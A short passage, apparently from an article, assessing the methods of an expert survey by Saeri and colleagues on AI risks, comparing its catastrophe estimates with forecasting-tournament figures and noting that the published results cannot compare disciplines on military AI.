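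Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such a survey may worry about AI more than most experts do, and that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than people with good forecasting records. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35%. But a catastrophe in those tournaments could mean at least 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

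The survey cannot show whether human-rights lawyers and catastrophic-risk researchers disagree about military AI, because the published results do not compare disciplines. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway, because the experts claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks on average, and most of them do not clearly belong to one group. A better survey would have separate questions on autonomous weapons, nuclear warning systems and cyberattacks, and would count deaths separately from financial losses.
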